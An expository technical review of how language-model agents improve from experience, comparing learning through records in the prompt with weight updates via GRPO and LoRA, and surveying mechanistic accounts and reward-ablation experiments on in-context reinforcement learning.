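# Learning from Feedback in the Prompt and Learning in the Weights: How Language Models Improve from Experience, and Where the Improvement Stops

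## Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers learned in training, and they persist when the prompt changes. The prompt is the text given to the model, which may include instructions, documents and a record of what it did earlier. An agent is a program in which such a model acts repeatedly, running commands or calling tools. Most people who build agents want them to improve with practice. They can put a record of earlier attempts and results into the prompt, or use the same results to adjust the weights.

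In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through the prompt and leaves its weights as they are. A weight update changes the weights, usually by gradient descent, which moves each one slightly in the direction that improves some score. This change to the weights remains when the prompt is gone. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, with different tasks and scoring, so the reported gains are hard to compare. Comparing them requires a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial, error and reward.

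### Three attempts at one coding task

Suppose an agent has to write a function that converts dates in any common format into one standard format. Ten unit tests, which are small automatic checks, determine whether the function works. The agent's first program passes four tests, its second passes seven and its third passes all ten.

The *state* is the situation in which the agent must choose, here the task description. The *action* is what the agent does, here writing a complete program. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent did, and here it can be the fraction of tests passed (0.4, then 0.7, then 1.0). One complete try is an *episode*, or attempt, and the record of its states, actions and observations is a *trajectory*. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) set up their coding tasks this way in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, so a single program is the whole episode.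 Most agents take more steps. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science that the same researchers used, the model issues one command after another (go to the kitchen, pick up the thermometer), and the trajectory alternates between what the model observed and what it did. A high reward at the end of a long trajectory doesn't show which steps earned it.

A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next action, given its weights and context. In symbols, it is π_θ(action | context), where θ stands for the weights and the bar means "given". If the architecture is fixed, experience can change the policy only by changing the weights or the context.

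On the prompt route, the context before attempt t is

C_t = (τ_1, r_1, ..., τ_{t-1}, r_{t-1})

where τ is a trajectory and r its reward. Before the first attempt at the date function this list is empty. Before the third it holds two flawed programs with their scores, 0.4 and 0.7. The weights are the same all three times, yet the policy is different each time, because the text to the right of the bar is different. On the weight route the list stays empty. The third attempt starts from the bare task description, and anything the model gained from the first two sits in a slightly altered θ.

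A model with fixed weights can improve over episodes when it sees its earlier trajectories and rewards. This is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. Systems differ in how they turn a past attempt into text. The simplest method, which Kwon and colleagues call *direct*, pastes in the raw trajectory and its reward. Other systems have the model write a *reflection*, a comment on what went wrong, and keep it for the next attempt.

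### What a single reward changes

The two routes differ most in what happens to a single piece of feedback. For example, an agent might have only two possible actions, A and B. It holds a score for each, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent picks A and receives a reward of 1. The baseline, which is the level a reward must exceed to count as good, is 0.5. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is also 0.5.

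*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the update. The chosen action's logit rises by the product of the learning rate, one minus that action's probability, and the reward minus the baseline. In this example, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other action's logit falls by the product of the learning rate, its own probability, and the same difference between reward and baseline. This product is also 0.125. With logits of +0.125 and −0.125, the softmax gives A a probability of about 56%.

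Every part of this step can be inspected. If the reward had been 0, the probability of A would have fallen to about 44%, and if it had been 0.5, the probabilities would not have changed. If the agent picks A again and earns another 1 against the same baseline, the probability of A rises to about 62%. This second step is slightly smaller in the logits because the update shrinks as the action becomes more likely. The rule amounts to stochastic gradient ascent on the expected reward, a standard result that *Beyond Softmax* (2025) restates, so on average the steps go in a direction that increases the expected reward.

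Suppose instead that the weights stay fixed and the prompt gains a line: "action A, reward 1". The model's probability of choosing A might rise to 51% or to 95%. It might even fall, if training has made the model more likely to try something new when the prompt contains an old answer. No learning rate sets the size of the change, and no baseline determines whether a reward of 0.4 is good or poor. The line works through habits that the model picked up from earlier text and earlier training, and there are several theories of how that happens. Finding the direction of the change takes an experiment, whereas a policy-gradient step has a known direction by construction.

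The two-action case makes learning in the weights look better than it is in one respect, because each action has its own logit. A language model computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update that makes one good program more likely also slightly changes what the model writes about everything else.

### GRPO and LoRA

Two techniques make weight updates practical for language models and recur in most experiments on this subject. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the three date programs were one such group, the mean would be 0.7, so the update would make the first program less likely and the third more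 likely, and would not push the second either way. When every attempt in a group fails equally, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no reward signal, which matters a good deal for tasks that a model never solves.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of values to train. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix and train two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the narrow matrices) of 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In reinforcement learning, LoRA does as well as training all the weights, even at small ranks, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, documentation from an AI company.

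### How the two routes compare

Learning in the prompt is faster than learning in the weights. A model can use a record of its last attempt in the next one, with no training in between. Training changes the weights in small steps, and *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 of them. It calls the adaptable text "fast weights" and the parameters "slow weights", applying an old distinction from neural network research to prompts.

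The weights have the advantage in persistence, because text influences the model only while it is in the prompt, whereas an update to the weights lasts until a later update undoes it. The weights also have more capacity, or at least the limits of the prompt are easier to see. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds fifty attempts, and adding another means removing something. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a second, less strict limit that applies before the window is full: models use long contexts unevenly, depending on where information appears in the text, so doubling the text does not double what the model gets out of it. The capacity of the weights grows with the size of the model.

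Learning in the prompt also adds computation to every later task, because the model has to process its retained history again each time. Providers can cache part of that work but can't eliminate it. Learning in the weights requires its extra computation during training. Engineers can merge a finished LoRA adapter into the original matrices, after which, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, the model takes no more computation to run than before. Training can therefore save more computation than it uses if an agent will do a thousand similar tasks, but not if it will do only three.

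People usually assume that weight updates endanger a model's other skills and that prompts do not. The first assumption has good support. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, then tried to teach it a fact-checking task by the same method. Its accuracy on the new task dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. But a model trained first on physics did learn the fact-checking task, reaching 19.9%. The damage also depends on the kind of training. Hou and colleagues review evidence that forgetting grows with the distance between the new policy and the old one. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find solutions close to the old policy, while fine-tuning on other people's examples can move the model much further from it.

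A prompt rewritten for a new subject can lose what it held about the old one, much as weights can. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model to three unrelated subjects in a row using GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Accuracy on financial questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage. After the biology stage, nearly all of that gain had disappeared, although no weight had changed. It is easy to undo such a loss by restoring the old prompt, but it is nearly as easy with a saved copy of the weights or a LoRA adapter kept separate from the base model.

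### Notes, databases and trained prefixes

Some systems are harder to classify. An agent might keep a notes file, add to it after every task and read it at the start of the next. The file can persist for years, as a weight update can, but it affects the model only when it is in the prompt. Without the file, the model's policy is exactly what it was before the first note. A weight update continues to affect the model even when the prompt contains no record of what was learned.

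Retrieval from a database works the same way with a selection step added. Mem0, a memory system, extracts short memories as the agent works and looks up the most relevant ones for each new step. The version tested in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) supplied ten at a time. The limit is now the quality of the search rather than storage, because a memory that the search misses has no influence. Neither retrieval nor a notes file is reliably cheaper than keeping the full history in context. In the same tests, a run with the full history cost about $30 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $18 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while a run with a notes file cost about $32 and $14.

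A trained prefix is hard to classify as learning in the prompt or learning in the weights. The model's weights stay frozen, but gradient descent adjusts a set of vectors placed before the prompt, where ordinary words would be. The model attends to these vectors as it attends to text, though they need not correspond to any words. Researchers classify the method differently. Hou and colleagues list such "soft prompts" among parametric methods. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for agents with separate memory modules, count them as external memory around an unchanged core model. Harrington and colleagues put Cartridges, a related method, under context compression, but note that it involves a sparse change of weights.

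Whether a trained prefix counts as learning in the prompt or in the weights is easier to decide from how experience changed it than from where its vectors sit, since an unmerged LoRA adapter is also a detachable addition to a frozen model. A loss function and a learning rate determined how far each number in the prefix moved, as in the 56% example, so for questions about learning from reward it belongs with the weights. For questions about capacity and compute per use, it behaves more like a prompt, because it takes up space in the context and the model must process it each time.

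### What counts as improvement

The three scores on the date function, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, could reflect learning, luck, or ability the model already had. The basic check is to compare them with a *stateless baseline*, in which the same model attempts each task with no memory and no weight updates. Asawa and colleagues define the gain on a task as the system's reward with accumulated experience minus its reward without it. The subtraction removes the effect of how hard the task is for that system. They then divide the gain by the largest gain possible, so an agent that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, on a scale that ends at 1, has achieved 25% of the possible improvement.

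Raw scores and gains can rank systems in opposite orders. With a notes file, GPT-5.4 had a higher normalised reward than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one benchmark (8.0% against 3.5%), but a much smaller gain (7.8% against 18.2%). Sonnet benefited more from its notes but started from a lower baseline. Interpreting a gain also requires looking at the scores with and without memory. On a task about querying an unfamiliar database, the best system showed a clear gain largely because it so often scored zero without memory, while with memory its score stayed above a minimum level.

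Repeated tries can also look like learning. If a model solves a task on 20% of independent tries, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. A chart of the best result so far would rise from 20% after one try to 89% after ten, even if the model learned nothing. Hou and colleagues distinguish learning from sampling and search by what persists afterwards. Sampling and search can improve the answer to one question, but they usually leave the system unchanged.

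Improvement should therefore be measured by the success rate of the tenth attempt alone. If it is still 20%, the nine records in the prompt have not helped. Memory can also lead to worse results than independent attempts, which at least differ from one another. In the extreme case, an agent copies out its old program each time, and its ten attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one. For this reason, Kwon and colleagues compare each learning curve with random sampling, in which the model makes the same number of attempts without seeing the earlier ones.

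Mirtaheri and colleagues designed their test to avoid this problem. Their agent meets a stream of related tasks and makes 16 parallel attempts at each new one, and its score is the average of those attempts. The agent can learn from the attempts only after making all 16. Further rounds on the same task feed the learning but don't count toward the score, so a rise in scores across the stream has to come from experience with earlier tasks. This is a stricter test than improvement on a single task, and it measures a different ability, since an agent could become very good at the date function and carry nothing over to the next problem.

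Weight updates need the same scrutiny. After training their mathematics model with GRPO, Shao and colleagues found that a majority vote among its answers was right on a larger share of problems, but the share on which at least one answer was right had not gone up. They concluded that training had made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. They suspected that the cause was their choice of training questions, all of which came from an earlier stage of the model's training.

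## How a record of past attempts changes the next output

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues stress in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that a model with fixed weights applies the same function before and after an agent observes its results. If the agent's third date program is better, the improvement must therefore come from how that function processes a longer text. Most language models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. Each step of their computation is simple enough to write down, but researchers disagree about what the steps compute together when the text is a record of attempts.

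### Attention, stored keys and values, and copying

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer. Within a layer, units called attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies every hidden state by three weight matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. A small feedforward network then processes that hidden state, and after the last layer the final token's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the examples in a prompt as temporary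 training data that change only the hidden states.

A token's keys and values do not depend on later tokens, so the software computes them once and keeps them in memory. The first two date programs affect the third attempt only through these stored keys and values.

Old material also takes attention away from useful material. If one useful token has a match score of 2 and two irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, the useful token gets 79% of the attention weight. With a hundred irrelevant tokens, it gets 7%. Trained heads can produce much larger gaps in score, but a longer record still divides the same total weight among more tokens.

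The best-understood use of attention is the *induction head*, a two-layer circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the first date program contained the name "fmt_list", which the tokenizer splits into "fmt" and "_list". In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward, so the position of "_list" now records that "fmt" came before it. When the model writes "fmt" again in its third attempt, a second-layer head matches it to that record, attends to "_list" and makes "_list" more likely as the next token. If "fmt" had three different continuations in the history, the head averages over them in proportion to how often each occurred.

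Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, traced how training builds this circuit, with a proof for a minimal task and a modified transformer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested actual language models by disabling their induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the context.

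Copying explains how old text gets into new text, but a plain induction head is as likely to copy a program that scored 0.4 as one that scored 0.7. Improvement requires a more selective mechanism, and there are three main accounts of what it is.

### Inference over tasks the model already represents

The first account treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. To predict the next word of a biography, a model has to work out that it is reading a biography. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and another example of the same kind, it can infer that the text pairs names with nationalities and complete "Marie Curie was" accordingly. In symbols,

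p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts, or hypotheses, that the model represents. More examples move probability toward the concept that fits them best.

Suppose the right hypothesis about the date tests starts at a probability of 0.1%, and each observation is three times as likely under it as under the alternatives. The odds begin at 1 to 999 and triple with each observation. The hypothesis is about 20% likely after five observations, 69% after seven, and 98% after ten. Behaviour can therefore change quite suddenly even though every observation carries the same weight. A prior of one in a billion only delays this, since 19 observations raise it above 50%. But a prior of zero stays at zero after any number of observations.

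The proof by Xie, Liang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the prompt's concept is among those in the training distribution. It also assumes that the model has learned that distribution perfectly and that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text from a chain of unobserved states. Under these conditions, if the concept is distinct enough from the others, prediction error approaches the optimum as the number of examples goes to infinity. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports another theoretical result, which bounds the error by log(N)/τ for N candidate components and a context of length τ. This bound halves when the context doubles and rises only slowly as candidates are added.

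*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian description to large language models, covering both examples in the prompt and direct changes to the model's internal activations. But a good fit to behaviour does not show that a model computes these probabilities internally, and the theory provides little information about which hypotheses a model trained on the internet holds.

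### Gradient steps inside the forward pass

The second account is that the layers carry out a small training run of their own. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one attention layer without the softmax ("linear attention") can reproduce one step of gradient descent on linear regression.

Suppose the prompt contains two examples of a rule y = wx, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for y when x is 3. Gradient descent starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2 first moves w to 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) / 2 = 1, so it predicts 3. A linear attention head can make the same prediction without computing w. It multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2, uses the products 3 and 6 to weight the values 2 and 4, and scales the sum of 30 by 0.1 to get 3. The right answer is 6. Each additional layer halves the remaining error, as another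 gradient step would, so a second layer brings the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of this kind on random regression problems and obtained weights that matched the construction. They expected the construction to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning in GPT models resembled explicit fine-tuning in several respects. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically for in-context learning, and that the hand-built weights did not resemble those of real models. In their tests on LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, examples in the prompt and gradient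 descent changed the output probabilities differently.

A later result looks stronger than it is. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a transformer block reading a context gives exactly the same output as a block without the context but with slightly different weights. The core of the algebra fits on one line. If attention produces the vector a without the context and a + d with it, and the next layer multiplies by a matrix W, then

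W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²) a

The added term is a matrix of rank one, like a very small LoRA adapter that lasts for a single computation. The identity shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a weight change. But it holds for any context, including a useless one, so it doesn't show whether the change reduces error.

### Imitating reinforcement learning

Regression examples come with the right answer, whereas an agent's record contains only actions and rewards. The third account proposes that transformers imitate the update rules of reinforcement learning. The best-studied candidate is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of each state, meaning the reward to expect from there on. After every step it computes

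TD error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent in ScienceWorld values the hallway at 0.2 and the kitchen, where the thermometer is, at 0.5. It walks into the kitchen and gets no reward. With γ at 0.9 the TD error is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and a learning rate of 0.2 raises the hallway's value to 0.25. In this way credit for a final reward works its way back to earlier steps.

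In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wang, Blaser and colleagues constructed weights that make each layer of a linear-attention transformer perform one temporal difference (TD) update. These weights also emerged when they trained such networks only to estimate values well on many random tasks. Their theory of why this happens covers a single layer. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the TD weights minimise a pretraining loss when all layers share the same weights and the number of layers goes to infinity.

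*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to softmax attention, which real transformers use. It guarantees that errors shrink with depth only if more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention goes to earlier visits to that same state, which is over 95% when γ is 0.9. A model that meets this condition is close to a lookup table and carries over little between similar situations.

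The work described above concerns judging a fixed policy. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) built a linear-attention block that performs SARSA and actor-critic, two standard methods for improving a policy. However, they trained the block to copy the updates these methods make, and it outputs new policy parameters that an outside program must use to collect the next trajectory.

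*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence from a language model. Llama 3 70B played a game of two left-or-right choices in which only the second choice earned a reward, so a good first choice required looking ahead. Over 30 episodes, the first seven with random moves, the model did clearly better than chance, and a TD-based learner described its choices better than a learner that valued only immediate reward. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into separate features, and found a feature whose activity correlated with the TD error at 0.58. Switching off this feature made the model play worse. However, the correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, the game is tiny, and the 8-billion-parameter version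 of Llama played at roughly chance level.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, connect prompts to the policy-gradient update. In their construction, attention moves the hidden state toward earlier outputs in proportion to their scores. If three date programs score 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the worst one still gets 19% of the total weight. The construction matches a policy gradient exactly only if the output layer is simplified and the mean score is first subtracted from each score, as in GRPO. Subtracting the mean changes the weights in this example to −0.3, 0 and +0.3.

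They also tested real models on rewriting prompts for reading-comprehension and arithmetic questions, with eight earlier outputs and their scores in the context. Outputs with higher scores tended to gain more probability, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74 across five open models. A gradient step on the same samples changed the probabilities in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.45, where 1 would mean identical directions. This measures how far a model moves toward repeating its better outputs, not whether it can write one better than all of them. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that some attention heads in Qwen3-32B attend more to high-reward answers and others to low-reward ones. Experiments that falsify the rewards can test whether a model needs correct ones at all.

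### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

The date tests might require the international standard format, which appears many times in the model's training data, so the feedback only has to identify the format. If the tests instead require a company's private format with an arbitrary rule about leap years, the feedback has to supply that rule.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found separate circuits for these two jobs in small two-layer transformers. The training sequences came from a limited set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. One circuit, an induction head, estimated the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, so it also worked on chains that were not in the training set. The other, a "task recognition head", averaged the sequence into a summary vector that identified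 one of the memorised chains. Replacing that vector with one from a different chain made the network predict according to that chain instead. Recognition needed a shorter sequence but failed on unfamiliar chains. The number of chains in training determined which circuit dominated.

Language models also contain compact task summaries. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) describes how averaging the outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads yields a "function vector" that makes a model perform a task with no examples in the prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) examined Llama, Qwen and Yi models on text classification with eight labelled examples. Some heads moved the hidden state toward the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and mostly different heads moved it toward the correct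 label for the given text.

Induction heads belonged mostly to the first group. This seems to contradict the Markov-chain result, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. In a Markov chain, the best prediction is what followed the current symbol earlier. But when the prompt is a list of film reviews, both labels have followed "Sentiment:", so copying identifies the possible labels but not which one fits the new review.

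How much a model learns also depends on how finely we describe the task. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could fit linear and non-linear functions from numerical examples alone. The particular coefficients were new to the models, though they had surely seen the families of functions before. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition in which every answer is one too high, and proposed that models handle it with a mechanism similar to the induction head, but one that carries over a function ("add one") instead of a token. Both cases can be described as Bayesian inference over a large, structured set of hypotheses, so it is hard to separate recognising a task from learning one in a real language model.

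### What each account predicts about a plateau

On the Bayesian account, improvement slows because the model has less uncertainty left to resolve. If it is 98% confident after ten observations, further evidence can add at most two percentage points. If the private date format is missing from the model's hypotheses, more attempts make it more confident in the nearest wrong format, and the score settles below the maximum. Repeated failures add almost no information because they are about equally likely under every remaining hypothesis. A hint that names the correct rule should then help more than another ten scores.

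Gradient steps in the forward pass would stop for a different reason: the number of layers limits the number of steps. More examples make each step more accurate but do not add steps. The regression problem above is nearly solved after ten layers, but on a problem that needs a thousand small corrections, the model would run out of layers while the error was still large.

If the model imitates reinforcement learning, the variety of attempts in the record matters most. When three date programs all score 0.7, subtracting the mean leaves each with a score of zero, so the policy-gradient version, like GRPO, has no signal to learn from. The convergence proof for softmax TD likewise assumes a trajectory that visits every state. An agent that keeps repeating its best attempt would stop improving even with plenty of room left in its context window.

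Kaneko and Baldwin ran their procedure for ten rounds on eight models, and each model's score rose quickly and then levelled off. They consider this compatible with their theory, which limits how far one update can shift the output, but note that the theory does not imply it. The curve would have this shape under any of the three accounts.

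## Whether the reward in the prompt does any of the work

Suppose the prompt contains two date programs, one with a score of 0.4 and one with a score of 0.7. If the model treats these scores as a reinforcement learner would, it becomes more likely to write programs like the better one and less likely to write ones like the worse. A better third attempt does not show that the model used the scores this way. The old programs might remind it of cases it had overlooked, whatever their scores, or it might be able to tell from the code which program is better. Kaneko and Baldwin's correlation between an output's score and its gain in probability does not rule out either possibility.

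A proper test of whether the model uses the reward keeps the attempts the same and changes only their scores. An experimenter can delete the scores, replace them with random numbers, or flip them, so that 0.4 becomes 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 0.3. Flipping is the most demanding test, because a model that learns from reward should then move toward the worse program. It also matters whether the model or ordinary code acts on the scores, since code can use them to decide what the model sees or does.

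### Systems in which code acts on the reward

In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) built an agent that played six toy games, with a learning algorithm that runs outside the model. Before each real move, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, predicted the next state of the game for each possible action, along with the reward, whether the game would end, and the action after that. Its prompts held examples from the agent's earlier games. A program then added up the predicted rewards, discounting later ones, and took the action with the highest total. In one game, the agent stands on a line of eight positions and earns a reward of 1 by choosing "try goal" at position 4. At position 3, trying the goal immediately is worth 0, while moving right first and then trying is worth 0.8 if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8.

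The largest Codex model learned good policies in all six games, while the smaller models did so in at most the simplest one. But the model never had to rank a reward of 1 above a reward of 0, because the program made that comparison.

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave the model more to do. In their Banking77 task, Llama 3.1 8B received customers' questions to a bank one at a time and had to name the purpose of each, without a list of the 77 possible labels. After each answer, the researchers added a comment to the prompt saying whether it was correct. Each question was new, so the model had to apply what it had learned from earlier ones.

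Accuracy stayed below 20% when the prompt included every past answer, but rose from 15% to 65% when it included only the correct ones. The correct-only version needed a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and its accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. To stabilise it, Monea and colleagues gave each stored answer a 10% chance of appearing in a given prompt. The changing selection of examples made the model try different labels without the high temperature, and accuracy rose more steadily on the three tasks with the most labels.

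They also varied the feedback under this sampling method. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 labels.

| Past answers in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Only wrong answers | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Right and wrong, inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Right and wrong, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
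| Right and wrong, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Only correct answers | 66.0% | 81.4% |

True feedback added 15 to 19 points over no feedback, so the model made some use of it. Removing the wrong answers added another 20 to 23 points. Every answer left in the prompt then carries the same praise, so the model has no scores to compare. Only the code that discards the failures uses the reward to tell answers apart, and the model learns from the remaining examples much as it would from a person's, though it still has to find them itself. The gains without feedback came to 14 points on both tasks under this sampling method, although Monea and colleagues call them negligible.

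The model made little use of its errors partly because, in this task, an error gives any learner little information. If 77 labels are equally likely, learning the correct one provides log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, while learning that one label is wrong provides log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits. But the wrong answers also did harm when they appeared alongside correct ones, which suggests that the model copied some of them despite the comments.

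The reward mattered most when the model's prior knowledge could not help. After the researchers replaced the label names with arbitrary codes, Llama still went from 2% to 45% on Banking77 when only its correct answers stayed in the prompt. In tests with arbitrary codes and no reward, they found no improvement.

### The case that the model itself uses the reward

*Reward Is Enough* describes a procedure with no filter. The prompt for each new attempt contains all earlier attempts at the same problem, their scores after the word "Reward", the task, and an instruction. One instruction is to write a response completely different from every earlier one, and another is to write a response that can earn a higher reward. In one version these two alternate, and in another the model chooses between exploring and improving.

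The largest gain came in the Game of 24, where the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With alternating instructions, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts. With 50 independent attempts per problem, it solved 49%, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick the best attempt. Luck therefore does not explain the gap. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on its own work, reached 47% and 44%.

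The scores in this game covered individual steps as well as the whole attempt. After each step, GPT-4.1, under a different prompt, judged whether the remaining numbers could make 24, and gave 3 for "sure" and 0 for "impossible". In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the policy model began with 10 − 4 = 6, which left 6, 9 and 13 and scored 3. It then computed 13 − 6 = 7, which scored 0. A reader of this record can keep the first step and change the second to get (13 − 9) × 6 = 24.

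Gains elsewhere were smaller. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best return of 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode rose from 22.5% to 46.7%, but Self-Refine reached 43.3%, only about one problem in thirty fewer. In creative writing, a separate judge preferred the method's passages to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best of the independent attempts 94% of the time.

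These comparisons show that the procedure works. The ablations, which are runs with one component changed, give evidence about why. Performance dropped when the researchers set every reward to zero, and also when they kept only the last three attempts. Asking only for different responses, with no rewards in the prompt, did much worse than the full method. Always asking for a higher reward, with true rewards in the prompt, did about as well as alternating between the two requests.

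This is evidence that the reward matters, but neither reward ablation isolates its effect. Setting every reward to zero marks every attempt as a failure, including the good ones, so it adds false information as well as removing true information. The run without rewards also changed the instruction, requiring the model to differ from every earlier attempt at every step, so it was not allowed to reuse 10 − 4 = 6, however promising that step was. *Reward Is Enough* reports no run that tests performance with flipped or random rewards.

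Its most interesting test used 30 research papers that appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The model saw only the titles and had to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that also appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion reached 0.46, while the reward-based prompt reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The extra information presumably came from the reward. However, recall does not penalise surplus words, so an abstract can score higher just by including more material, and there was no run with false rewards to check how much of the gain came that way.

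Attention heads in Qwen3-32B provide cleaner evidence that the model processes the reward values. The researchers gave identical passages a random reward of 1 or 10 and compared the model's attention with its attention when all rewards were 1. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to a passage correlated significantly with its reward, about six times the number expected by chance. A model must attend to rewards to learn from them, but these correlations don't show that the rewards affect its output.

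### Changing only the reward

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing tests. In their main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 80 Python problems, 40 from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+, and 10 attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. Past attempts accumulated, and each coding prompt showed ten of them chosen at random. The experiment compared true, flipped, random and omitted rewards.

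The model did clearly better than independent attempts on all three benchmarks, whether the rewards in the prompt were true, random, or missing. The differences between these three conditions were within the variation between repeated runs. Flipped rewards lowered the coding curves slightly, but those curves stayed closer to the one for true rewards than to the one for independent attempts. Results for Llama-3.1-8B in ScienceWorld were similar. A reinforcement learner with flipped rewards should have done no better than independent attempts, and probably worse.

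The averages do not rule out a modest effect of the reward. On MBPP+, the share of tests passed was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098). On HumanEval+, it was 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing ones (−0.056 to 0.130). The upper end of that second interval, 13 percentage points, would be a worthwhile gain. The statistical tests also omit flipped rewards, which should produce the largest difference. When the researchers sorted the accumulated results task by task, as much as half of the improvement on MBPP+ depended on the reward.

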